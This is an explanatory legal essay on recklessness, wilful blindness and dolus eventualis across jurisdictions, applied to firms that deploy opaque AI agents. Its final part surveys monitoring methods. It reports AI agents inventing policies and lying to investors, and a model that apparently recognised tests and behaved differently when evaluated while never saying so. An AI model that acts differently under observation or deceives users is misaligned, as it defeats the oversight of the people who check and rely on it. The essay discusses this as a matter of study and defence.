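English law once allowed a person to be found reckless about damaging property if the risk was obvious and he gave it no thought, a rule the House of Lords set in *R v Caldwell* (1981). Two boys aged 11 and 12 later set fire to newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to burn itself out, but it spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Under *Caldwell*, the jury had to judge the boys by what an ordinary adult would have noticed, and it convicted them.

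The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the *Caldwell* test in *R v G* (2003). According to Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought it wrong to punish people, especially children, for missing a danger that somebody else would have foreseen. A person is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The words "substantial" and "gross deviation" do not appear in this test, so a small risk can be enough if there was no good reason to take it.

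English courts have not settled whether taking a risk must be unreasonable to count as reckless when the risk concerns a circumstance rather than a result. In *R v BCZ* (2025), a father had pulled his four-year-old son's ear to discipline him. The prosecution argued that he was reckless if he knew that the way he did it was likely to cause unnecessary suffering, and that the jury did not have to consider whether taking the risk was reasonable. The Court of Appeal did not decide the point. It allowed his appeal because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether he was aware of the risk.

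The answer could matter a great deal to companies that deploy AI agents, because every company that runs a language model knows that some of the model's statements may be false. Falsity counts as a circumstance. If awareness of the risk were enough for recklessness about a circumstance, a company could be reckless about falsity even if it had sensible reasons for using the model and had taken every reasonable precaution.

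Australia's federal Criminal Code is closer to the American definition. Under section 5.4, a person is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and it is unjustifiable to take it in the circumstances known to him. This test applies to both circumstances and results, and does not require a gross deviation. In Canada, judges define recklessness. In *Sansregret*, the rape case that also dealt with willful blindness, the Supreme Court of Canada described a reckless person as one who sees the risk and takes the chance. In *R v Zora* (2020), a case about breaching bail conditions, the Court referred to a "substantial and unjustified" risk.

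### Obvious risks that nobody noticed

Under some civil and regulatory standards, a person who misses an obvious risk is still reckless. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court interpreted a federal law on credit reports that makes companies pay extra damages for willful violations. It held that "willful" includes reckless, and that recklessness in civil law covers taking an unjustifiably high risk that the company either knew about or should have known about because it was so obvious. A customer suing under such a law does not need evidence that anyone at the company thought about the risk.

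The same court had described this civil standard in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) and declined to apply it to prison officials whom inmates accuse of cruel and unusual punishment. Such officials are liable only if they actually knew of the danger. But the court added that jurors may infer from the obviousness of a danger that an official knew of it, so the two standards can lead to the same verdict. Where actual knowledge is required, a defendant can still try to persuade the jury that he did not notice the danger.

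Indifference is harder to classify. In *R v Sheppard* (1981), the House of Lords held that parents who failed to get medical help for a sick child could be convicted if they knew that the child's health might be at risk, or if they did not know because they did not care. In *BCZ*, both sides accepted that courts must now read *Sheppard* in light of *R v G*. In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, the law professor Richard Epstein considers a company that does not care. He thinks that prosecutors could have shown reckless disregard if Ford had built a car that was liable to explode and, out of utter indifference to its customers, had refused to run any safety tests. Under the Model Penal Code, prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody at Ford was aware of the risk.

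### The Pinto trial

In August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car burst into flames, and Judy Ulrich, her sister Lynn and their cousin Donna died. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide. The case was the first criminal prosecution of an American corporation over a defective product, according to The Michigan Daily's *Ford found innocent in Pinto homicide case* (1980).

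Indiana had only allowed such charges against corporations since 1977, four years after Ford built the car, so Ford argued that the state was applying the law retroactively. The judge let the case go ahead because, as Time's *A charge of company crime* reported, the state was prosecuting Ford for allegedly leaving the car on Indiana's roads while knowing about its defects, not for the design itself.

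The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, set out to prove that Ford knew the fuel tanks of early Pintos were likely to rupture in rear-end crashes. According to Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial*, he said the company had done a cost-benefit analysis and decided against a $6.65 part that would have helped protect the tanks. Ford's critics said its own tests on prototypes had shown that the rear end was vulnerable at about 20 miles per hour. But the jury never saw Ford's test results on earlier Pintos, because the judge ruled that those cars differed too much from the 1973 model. Epstein, who thought Ford should never have been prosecuted, still called this ruling "questionable".

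Ford's lawyers argued that the Pinto was as safe as its competitors. More than 90 percent of American cars had their fuel tanks in the same position, and Ford's engineers bought Pintos for their own families. A hospital orderly testified that Judy Ulrich had told him, shortly before she died, that her car was stationary when the van hit it. If so, the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, an impact that the defense said no subcompact could have withstood.

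*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article, includes figures that support part of Ford's case. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for compact and subcompact cars in general. But in another comparison, limited to fires in rear-end collisions, the Pinto's fatality rate was about a fifth higher than that of similar cars. The prosecution was about rear-end collisions, so the second comparison is closer to the risk at issue, although the article notes that differences between the cars make it hard to interpret.

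Ford had also announced a recall before the crash, in June 1978. Federal regulators had tested some early Pintos and announced that year that their fuel systems had a safety defect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ford Pinto Case*. WRTV's *1980* (2020) reports that Mattie Ulrich, the mother of two of the victims, told the court her recall notice arrived in February 1979, six months after the girls died.

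The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. Its foreman said the state "never presented enough evidence", and Cosentino blamed the judge's rulings on crash tests. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would have decided if they had seen everything Ford knew. In *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited*, Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002) interviewed 22 participants and observers two decades later and concluded that the case had influenced the development of corporate liability despite the acquittal.

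The trial also raised the question of when a company may knowingly trade safety for cost. Epstein pointed out that civil courts expect manufacturers to make this trade, since no car can be perfectly safe. He considered the accusation that Ford had refused to add a $10 part that would have prevented an estimated 180 deaths and a similar number of injuries. Adding it to 20 million vehicles would have cost $200 million, or about $1.1 million for each death and accompanying injury. He argued that if the law values a death and an injury together at less than that, Ford made the right decision under civil liability rules, and it would be wrong to convict the company for following them.

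This is a good argument against treating every cost-benefit analysis as evidence of guilt. It would also be perverse to punish companies for writing their calculations down. But Epstein went further and said prosecutors had to show that Ford believed the car should never have been sold. The Code's definition requires less. A company must know about the risk, but it does not have to agree with the jury that the risk was unjustified.

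### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reports that, according to federal investigators, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle in the last six seconds before the crash. It determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was in control. The company relied on the driver to step in, but the system was not designed to alert her.

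Uber had turned off the automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Fortune (2019). So the company had some awareness that its software could make the car behave unpredictably, and it knew the car would not make an emergency stop by itself. As a precaution, it relied on a person to watch the road for hours while usually doing nothing. Vasquez was reportedly streaming a television show on her phone before the crash.

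In a March 2019 letter, a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber and might reveal little about developers' liability in future cases. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

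### Knoller's dogs

Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers in San Francisco who kept two Presa Canarios, a breed of large guard dog. Bane weighed 150 pounds and Hera 130. The woman who had raised the dogs told Knoller that they had killed her sheep, and later said that Hera should be shot. A veterinarian wrote to Knoller that the dogs had no training and would be "a liability in any household". He mentioned a recent attack by large dogs in which a boy lost an arm.

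The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Knoller* lists many of the about 30 incidents that followed. Hera bit a neighbor, and when he complained, Noel answered, "Um, interesting." One of the dogs lunged at the stomach of a woman who was eight months pregnant. Bane bit Noel's finger so badly during a dogfight that he needed surgery. Several people advised the couple to muzzle or train the dogs, but they did neither. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane. In January 2001, she took him through their apartment building without a muzzle, and he killed their neighbor Diane Whipple outside her front door.

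Prosecutors charged Knoller with second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter and owning a mischievous animal that caused a death. She testified that nobody could have anticipated such an attack by a dog she knew as "gentle and loving". The jury convicted her on all three counts and convicted Noel, who was not there when Whipple died, of the two lesser offenses.

The murder charge required more than ordinary recklessness, and three courts disagreed about how much more:

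- The trial judge thought that Knoller had to know there was a high probability of somebody's death. He was sure she knew that the dogs would hurt someone, but he believed her when she said she had no idea Bane could do what he did, and he granted her a new trial for murder.
- The state Court of Appeal thought it was enough if she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury.
- The Supreme Court of California rejected both views in 2007. Knoller had to know that her conduct endangered somebody's life, but she did not have to think death probable.

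The case returned to the trial court, where a different judge reinstated the murder conviction in 2008 and sentenced Knoller to 15 years to life.

### Specific warnings and the response to them

Just Security compares these three cases and concludes that liability may depend on how predictable the specific harm was and how the defendant responded to warning signs. *Knoller* fits this well. There were repeated warnings that these particular dogs might attack a person, and a muzzle would have cost little. The couple's convictions depended on how the dogs had behaved before and what Knoller and Noel had done about it. The convictions did not require an explanation of why Bane attacked Whipple on that day and not another, which nobody could give.

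Ford also had a specific warning about rear-end fires in early Pintos, but it had announced a recall before the crash, and jurors could disagree about whether it should have acted faster. Uber knew about a more general weakness in its software and had put a driver in the car to compensate. That was a poor precaution, but it is hard to call it complete indifference.

The three outcomes are hard to compare. The Ford jury did not see some of the most important evidence, and the prosecutor in the Uber case gave no reasons. *Knoller* is the only case in which a high court explained what the defendant had to know, and that defendant was an individual who had received most of the warnings herself. In a large company, the warnings may be scattered among many employees.

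### Endangerment offenses

Whether a reckless person kills anyone depends partly on luck. If the hallway had been empty when Knoller walked Bane through it that afternoon, she would have been just as careless. Endangerment offenses punish people for creating a risk, even if no harm follows.

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. Arizona's offense, to which Vasquez pleaded guilty, is narrower in one respect because it requires a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Similarly, under the English offense in *BCZ*, a parent can be guilty of assaulting a child in a manner likely to cause unnecessary suffering even if the child does not suffer.

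The indictment against Ford also accused it of recklessly creating a substantial risk of bodily harm to the three young women. Epstein objected that they faced the same risk as anyone else who bought a 1973 Pinto, so on that theory every sale was a crime and the deaths were only "a dramatic detail". His objection applies even more strongly to software, since a company can release the same agent to millions of people in a day. But an endangerment charge requires prosecutors to prove that the company was aware of the danger and had no adequate justification for it, so many ordinary products with known risks would be excluded.

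Most of these offenses also cover only physical danger. A company that recklessly lets an agent control a vehicle or a medical device could commit one of them before anyone is hurt. If the danger is that an agent will leak confidential files or empty a bank account, prosecutors would usually need a different offense. The federal provision on recklessly damaging computers applies only once there is damage.

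## How do civil-law countries and international courts judge the same conduct?

A common-law defendant who consciously takes an unjustifiable risk can be reckless even if he hopes that nothing will go wrong. In Germany and several other civil-law countries, that hope can make a crime negligent rather than intentional. Under their law, a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it has a form of intent called dolus eventualis. Someone who foresees the result but trusts that it will not happen is only consciously negligent.

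Suppose two hunters shoot at a rustling bush, and each realizes that a hiker could be behind it. The first does not want to hurt anybody, but would rather risk killing a hiker than lose a boar. The second saw the only hikers in the area leave an hour ago and sincerely trusts that nobody is there. If each kills a hiker, the first acted with dolus eventualis and the second with conscious negligence.

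German law has no category of recklessness between intent and negligence, according to *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory*. Whether someone acted intentionally or negligently can therefore decide whether they committed a crime. Germany punishes negligent killing, for example, but not negligent fraud or property damage.

### The Berlin car race

Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men, called H. and N. in the published rulings, raced their cars along the Kurfürstendamm, a shopping street in Berlin. H. drove through a red light at 160 to 170 kilometers per hour and hit a car crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene. A Berlin court convicted both racers of murder and sentenced them to life in prison.

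They appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2018), which restated the test for dolus eventualis in cases of killing. The person must recognize death as a possible and not entirely remote result, and must approve of it or at least resign themselves to it for the sake of their goal, even if it is unwelcome. A consciously negligent person does not agree to the result and trusts "seriously and not just vaguely" that it will not happen.

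The BGH overturned both convictions, partly because the trial court had dated the men's intent too late. The trial court found that they accepted somebody's death "at the latest" when they entered the junction. By then neither could have prevented the crash, and intent does not count if a person forms it only after the last chance to act differently.

The trial court had also dismissed the danger to the racers themselves, saying that drivers of such cars feel as safe as if they were in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that no such general rule exists. A driver who realizes that a crash could injure him may well trust that there will be no crash, so the trial court should have examined what these two men thought.

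A second trial produced more detailed findings. H. had seen the red light from about 250 meters away, when he could still have braked, and had accelerated as hard as he could. He knew he would see any crossing car too late. He thought he might hit one from the side and kill the people in it, but he expected his own car's safety features to limit him to minor injuries. He accepted this because he wanted to win.

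The BGH (2020) upheld H.'s murder conviction. It said that judges should consider how dangerous H. thought this particular kind of accident would be for him. Whether he trusted that he would avoid a worse crash was irrelevant, because the accident he had accepted was the one that happened. The court overturned N.'s conviction again because H.'s car had hit the victim, and the evidence showed that the two had agreed to race, not that they had jointly decided to risk killing someone.

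The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2022) later rejected a complaint against the murder conviction and regarded the case law on this distinction as settled. Kubiciel, a law professor in Augsburg, objected that no judgment will fully convince if judges apply ambiguous standards to behavior that is hard to explain rationally. His objection is serious because H.'s life sentence depended on what went through his mind in a few seconds, which judges had to infer from his motives, his personality and the danger of the drive.

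Companies usually take longer to decide, and they leave emails and test results behind. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that writes to investors, suppose the manager in charge hears that it lied in a trial run. She has engineers retrain it, sees no lies in a second trial and launches it. If it lies again, she is probably consciously negligent at most, because she had reasons for her trust. But if she launches it unchanged to meet a deadline and tells a colleague it will probably be fine, a court could call her trust vague and find that she accepted the lies.

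The rule about timing also helps a deployer less than it helps a driver. A person who forms intent later can still be guilty if they then fail to take a required step that would have prevented the harm. A manager who first learns about the lies a month after launch can usually still switch the system off. If she leaves it running, she may have intent for every lie that follows.

### Ignorance and indifference in German law

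Under section 16 of the German Criminal Code, people act intentionally only if they know the facts that make up the offense. The Max Planck Institute explains that any mistake about those facts excludes intent, even if the mistake was the person's own fault. A courier who believes that a suitcase contains only clothes does not intend to smuggle drugs, however foolish the belief.

People who avoid finding out can still have intent under German law, because they usually suspect something already. If a courier thinks a suitcase may contain drugs and carries it anyway without looking inside, a German court can find dolus eventualis without any doctrine of willful blindness. Her suspicion can even be weaker than in the United States, where a willfully blind person must believe that the fact is highly probable. In Germany, a possibility that is not entirely remote can be enough, though prosecutors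 must also show that she accepted it.

The rule still protects people who care so little about others that the danger never occurs to them, an advantage that the German legal theorist Günther Jakobs objected to. He also pointed out that the law treats ignorance of legal rules more harshly than ignorance of danger. A person who could have found out that their conduct was illegal still commits an intentional crime and can at most get a lower sentence.

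German courts have not always required the same degree of acceptance. In one case after the Second World War, robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to overcome his resistance. They saw that he might die and very much hoped he would not, but the BGH found they had intended his death because they carried on anyway. In a later case, a man who knew about the danger of passing on HIV had unprotected sex. The BGH held that he had not accepted his partner's death, because people must overcome a natural inhibition before they decide to kill. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* treats the two rulings as hard to reconcile.

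The same article suggests that German courts may still apply an older and stricter test to economic crimes, under which the defendant must have inwardly approved of the result. If so, prosecutors would find it harder to prove intent when an agent defrauds customers than when it injures them. A deployer can easily show that it disapproved of fraud in general, and most companies have a policy against it.

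### Italy, the Netherlands and France

In December 2007, a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off spending money on its fire protection. A trial court convicted Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, of intentional homicide on the basis of dolus eventualis, and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years in prison. An appeal court found him only consciously negligent.

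Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, agreed with the appeal court in 2014. It held that a person who knowingly runs a risk acts with intent only if he clearly foresaw the result, weighed it against his goal and decided to go ahead even if that meant causing it. The court listed evidence that judges can use, such as how likely the result was, how far the conduct fell short of accepted standards and how the result would harm the defendant himself. It said judges should also ask whether he would have done the same had he been certain of the result.

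This last question makes it hard to convict managers of intentional crimes over accidents. A fatal fire costs a company far more than the company saves by not installing sprinklers, so managers who had been certain of the fire would almost always have installed them. The same reasoning applies to an agent that might wipe a client's database. It applies less to an agent that might mislead customers into buying more, because the company could profit from that harm for years.

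Dutch courts ask whether the person consciously accepted a considerable chance of the result. In 1996 the Dutch Supreme Court overturned a drunk Porsche driver's conviction for intentional killing. He had caused a deadly head-on collision while overtaking, but he had broken off several earlier attempts, which suggested that he did not accept a crash that could also have killed him.

In 2003 the same court said that a chance does not become "considerable" merely because the harm would be very serious. Under common-law recklessness, by contrast, even a small risk can be too much if the possible harm is bad enough. Suppose a company deploys an agent despite a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will shut down a hospital's ventilators. An American jury could well find this reckless, but a Dutch court might find the chance too small to establish intent, regardless of how many patients were in danger.

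Similar terms can also mean different things in different countries. French *dol éventuel* sounds like the German concept, but *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* compares it to conscious negligence. A French textbook example is a driver who overtakes just before the top of a hill. French law treats this as the separate fault of deliberately putting another person in danger, not as intent.

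### Deliberate ignorance in Spain

Spain has dolus eventualis too, but its Supreme Court also borrowed willful blindness from the common law, calling it *ignorancia deliberada* (deliberate ignorance). *La ignorancia deliberada en España* (Borges Terra, 2025) traces its first use to a judgment of 10 January 2000. Later judgments repeated the principle that people must answer for the consequences if they could and should have known something, chose not to know it and benefited from their ignorance. Courts have used the doctrine in cases of drug trafficking, fraud and money laundering.

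Borges Terra shows that the idea was not entirely foreign. Catholic canon lawyers had long written about people who stay ignorant in order to sin more freely, such as a man who does not want to know whether today is a fast day. In the nineteenth century, a commentator on the Spanish Criminal Code applied similar reasoning to a jeweler who buys fine jewels cheaply from a beggar and later says he had not heard of any theft.

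The Supreme Court made its most careful attempt to define the doctrine in 2012. A man had carried a backpack containing a submachine gun to a hideout of ETA, the Basque separatist armed group. The court set out three requirements:

1. The person is not sufficiently aware of all the elements of the offense, although they cannot be entirely unaware of them.
2. The person decides to remain ignorant for some time, although the information is available.
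3. The person does so in order to benefit from the ignorance and escape criminal responsibility.

The court then said there was no doubt about the man's dolus eventualis. It was easy to guess that a backpack on its way to an ETA hideout might contain weapons, and he did not care. So the court did not need the new doctrine to convict him.

Feijoo Sánchez (2015), in *La teoría de la ignorancia deliberada en Derecho penal*, argues that the doctrine of deliberate ignorance turns negligence into intent. Under Article 14.1 of the Spanish Criminal Code, a person who makes an avoidable mistake about the facts of an offense can be guilty of negligence at most. The article makes no exception for people who preferred not to know, and Feijoo Sánchez concludes that only the legislature could create one. Borges Terra agrees, and adds that courts that created one themselves would be extending criminal law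 by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage.

He also worries that there is no limit to what a deliberately ignorant person could be held liable for. A courier might think he is carrying drugs when somebody has hidden a bomb in the suitcase. The courier knows he is doing something illegal and has chosen not to ask questions. If the law treats that choice as a substitute for knowledge, he could be guilty of murdering everyone the bomb kills, although he never thought anybody was in danger.

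A similar case reached the Supreme Court in 2006. A truck driver had carried stolen goods along with a package containing bomb-making material. The trial court convicted him over the stolen goods but doubted that he knew about the explosives. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that a person who does not want to know cannot plead ignorance. The driver won because the police had recorded two other people agreeing to wrap the package well so that he would not discover its contents. Feijoo Sánchez finds it disturbing that the driver seems to have escaped conviction over the explosives only because this recording existed.

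Some Spanish judges share these concerns. In 2009 the Supreme Court warned that the doctrine could become a way to avoid proving knowledge, and said that a conviction must rest on what the accused knew, not on what he should have known. In other judgments, courts have tried to limit the doctrine to people such as bankers, who are required by regulation to check where money comes from. If such people ignore that duty, a court may more reasonably infer that they did not care where the money came from.

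Feijoo Sánchez thinks that a person who has well-founded suspicions, leaves them unresolved and goes ahead already has dolus eventualis. A negligent person, by contrast, sees the harm as an abstract or statistical possibility and dismisses it in the case at hand. For AI, this supports the distinction between general opacity and a specific suspicion. A company that knows that language models sometimes make false statements, but wrongly thinks that its own agent is reliable enough, would be negligent. If the company has seen its agent lie about a particular product and redeploys it without checking, it would find it much harder to argue that it saw the harm as only an abstract possibility.

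The strongest defender of the Spanish doctrine is Ramon Ragués i Vallès, whose work Borges Terra describes. He accepts that dolus eventualis covers most of these cases, but not all. In one of his examples, a mayor who issues traffic fines signs everything his staff give him without reading it, and a subordinate slips in the name of somebody he wants to harm. The mayor does not suspect that this document is improper, so he lacks dolus eventualis. Ragués i Vallès would still punish people as if they had acted intentionally when they could and should have found out, but chose not to in order to enjoy the benefits of ignorance without the risks. He argues that otherwise the public would lose confidence in the law and offenders would succeed in their plan to escape it.

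The company whose AI system writes to investors resembles this mayor if nobody there reads the messages or suspects a particular lie. Under Ragués i Vallès's theory, the company's managers could be guilty of an intentional crime if they left the messages unread to protect themselves. Under Feijoo Sánchez's reading of the code, they would be negligent at most. His reading fits the wording of Article 14.1 better. Spanish legislators can also close gaps in other ways, as they did for money laundering by making gross negligence a crime.

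### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The ICC has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, according to *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026). Recklessness is therefore not enough for most crimes before the ICC, because knowing that a result might occur does not count as knowing that it will.

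The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard for attacks on civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes it a war crime to willfully make civilians the object of an attack. The tribunal followed the Red Cross commentary on this rule, which counts recklessness as willful and defines it as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

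This kind of recklessness is closer to dolus eventualis than to the Model Penal Code's version, which does not depend on whether the person accepted the harm. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, such as acting without thinking about the consequences.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors responsible for crimes by people under their effective control if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Military commanders are responsible if they knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known", a standard that resembles negligence. Other superiors, such as government ministers, are responsible only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, which is closer to willful blindness.

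### The general and the weapon

Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city. He knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. He is under pressure to get results, so he dismisses concerns about such errors and lets the weapon operate independently. It identifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

The table applies the different standards to him.

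| Standard | What prosecutors would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 30 | He meant the weapon to hit civilians or was aware that it would | Probably not guilty, unless such errors were so common that he expected them |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | He accepted the possibility that it would hit civilians | Could be guilty of attacking civilians |
| Dolus eventualis, as in Germany | He recognized that it might kill civilians and resigned himself to this | Could be guilty of intentional killing, unless he had serious reasons to trust the weapon |
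| Model Penal Code recklessness | He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from proper conduct | Probably reckless, even if he hoped for the best |
| Article 28 | His subordinates committed crimes, and he knew or should have known | Probably not responsible, because a weapon is not a subordinate |

Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator if recklessness is enough. Some scholars would say he committed the crime through the weapon, as if it were an innocent person he had tricked. Coco finds it simpler to treat the weapon as a tool, since it is not a person.

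Article 28 fits the case badly, even though "should have known" is the easiest standard in the table to satisfy. The article applies only if subordinates commit a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. The general might still be responsible if human soldiers misused the weapon and he should have known about it. His superior might also be responsible for failing to stop him, but only if the general had committed a crime.

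Under Article 30, much depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes. If it has misidentified civilians in two out of ten thousand strikes, the general is not aware that the next strike will hit civilians, but he can be almost certain that some of the next hundred thousand will. Article 30 does not settle whether near certainty that a long campaign will hit civilians counts as knowledge that one particular school will be hit. Companies face the same problem when an agent with a low error rate handles millions of conversations.

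The general does not have to understand why the weapon makes these mistakes. Coco discusses the suggestion that users of AI should have an advanced understanding of how a system works, and the reply that this would be an unreasonable burden and that courts should ask what effects the user expected in the particular setting. The second approach is more practical for opaque systems. Even if nobody can explain how the weapon tells a teacher from a soldier, the earlier incidents showed the general that it sometimes fails to.

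The developer of the weapon would be harder to convict at the ICC. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and few developers want their systems to kill civilians. Other international tribunals have found it enough that the person knew they were assisting a crime. Under either rule, a human must have committed the crime that the developer assisted. If the general lacked the mental state that the crime requires, there may be no crime for the developer to have assisted.

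Coco suggests that states could consider lower mental thresholds for such cases. Negligence would cover commanders and developers who deploy a weapon after inadequate testing. Strict liability, which the legal scholar Christine Carpenter has proposed for exceptionally dangerous AI attacks, would not require proof of their mental state. It would break sharply with the principles of international criminal law, which has deliberately reserved convictions for people with a highly culpable state of mind.

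## What can a deployer find out about an opaque agent?

As of late 2026, a deployer can often measure how frequently an agent misbehaves in the situations the deployer thinks to test. The deployer can rarely learn why the agent misbehaves, and can't be sure it has thought of every situation that matters. Some legal tests depend on what a person could have found out. In Singapore, for example, Adili was acquitted because no inquiry open to him would have revealed the drugs in his suitcase.

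A deployer can learn about an opaque agent mainly by testing it, reading its written reasoning, examining its internal activity, studying its logs, and relying on reports from the developer or outside auditors. The UK government's AI Security Institute studies how well such methods work, and its *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

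### Behavioral tests

The simplest method is to test the agent and count its mistakes. Suppose the shop with the refund agent simulates 3,000 conversations and finds no invented refund policies. The true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would make no mistakes in 3,000 conversations about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would invent about 1,000 policies over a million real conversations. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 conversations would pass the same test about 74 percent of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against frequent mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones, and both conclusions assume that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

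Tests can also reveal what triggers a behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and checks whether the behavior becomes more or less common. In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

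In another case, closer to what a deployer might face, a model invented a file name when it tried to use a tool. Its instructions were to respond with "NO other text". When the system removed this rule, the model's response mentioned that the file was missing.

Deployers often write such instructions themselves, so they may be better placed than the developer to find this kind of problem. Each investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments, costs roughly $1 to $2, and requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. But if a deployer deletes a rule and sees the fabrication stop, it has learned something useful even if it misunderstands the reason.

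### Models that recognize a test

A test can mislead if the model recognizes it and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognizing a test 16 percent of the time when researchers checked whether it would take destructive actions while writing code. Its output never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

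These figures come from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied it at 50 random points in each transcript (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They counted a transcript if the text from at least one point suggested that the model recognized a test. An automated grader judged the texts and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 texts.

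This agreement shows that the grader read the texts much as a person would, but not that the texts were accurate. Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, the researchers changed conditions in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious, such as rewriting a test to be more realistic. The measured awareness moved in the expected direction each time, which is reasonable evidence that the tool was detecting something real.

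Although the figures don't show how Claude would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test, they give deployers a reason to make their tests realistic. The shop could replay old customer conversations with the personal details changed, and connect the agent to a working copy of the refund system instead of telling it to imagine one.

### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) both report that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do.

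If the refund agent writes in its reasoning that it will make up a policy to calm a customer, the shop has strong evidence of a problem. The shop learns much less from reasoning that looks innocent, and it may not see all of the reasoning, because some providers share only a summary.

### How a tool turns internal activity into words

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. When a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. These numbers affect what the model writes next, but they mean nothing to a human reader. Anthropic's tool for translating them, a natural language autoencoder, works as follows:

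1. Researchers record an activation from one of the model's inner layers as it processes a piece of text.
2. A second copy of the model receives this activation and writes a short description of it in ordinary language.
3. A third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

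Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstruction by the fraction by which it reduces the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. Their versions of the tool for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and used the third copy to turn the edited text back into numbers. When they adjusted Claude's activation accordingly, it usually stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but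 it suggests that the description captured part of what Claude was planning.

The tool has also helped researchers solve a practical problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

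### Why the description can be wrong

Training rewards a description for helping the third copy reconstruct the numbers, whether or not the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a hotel porter sent to fetch "the doctor's suitcase" may bring the right one even if its owner is a dentist.

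This has happened with a small open model. A version of the tool that started from deliberately false descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as accurately as a normal version, but more than 99 percent of its statements about the text were still false.

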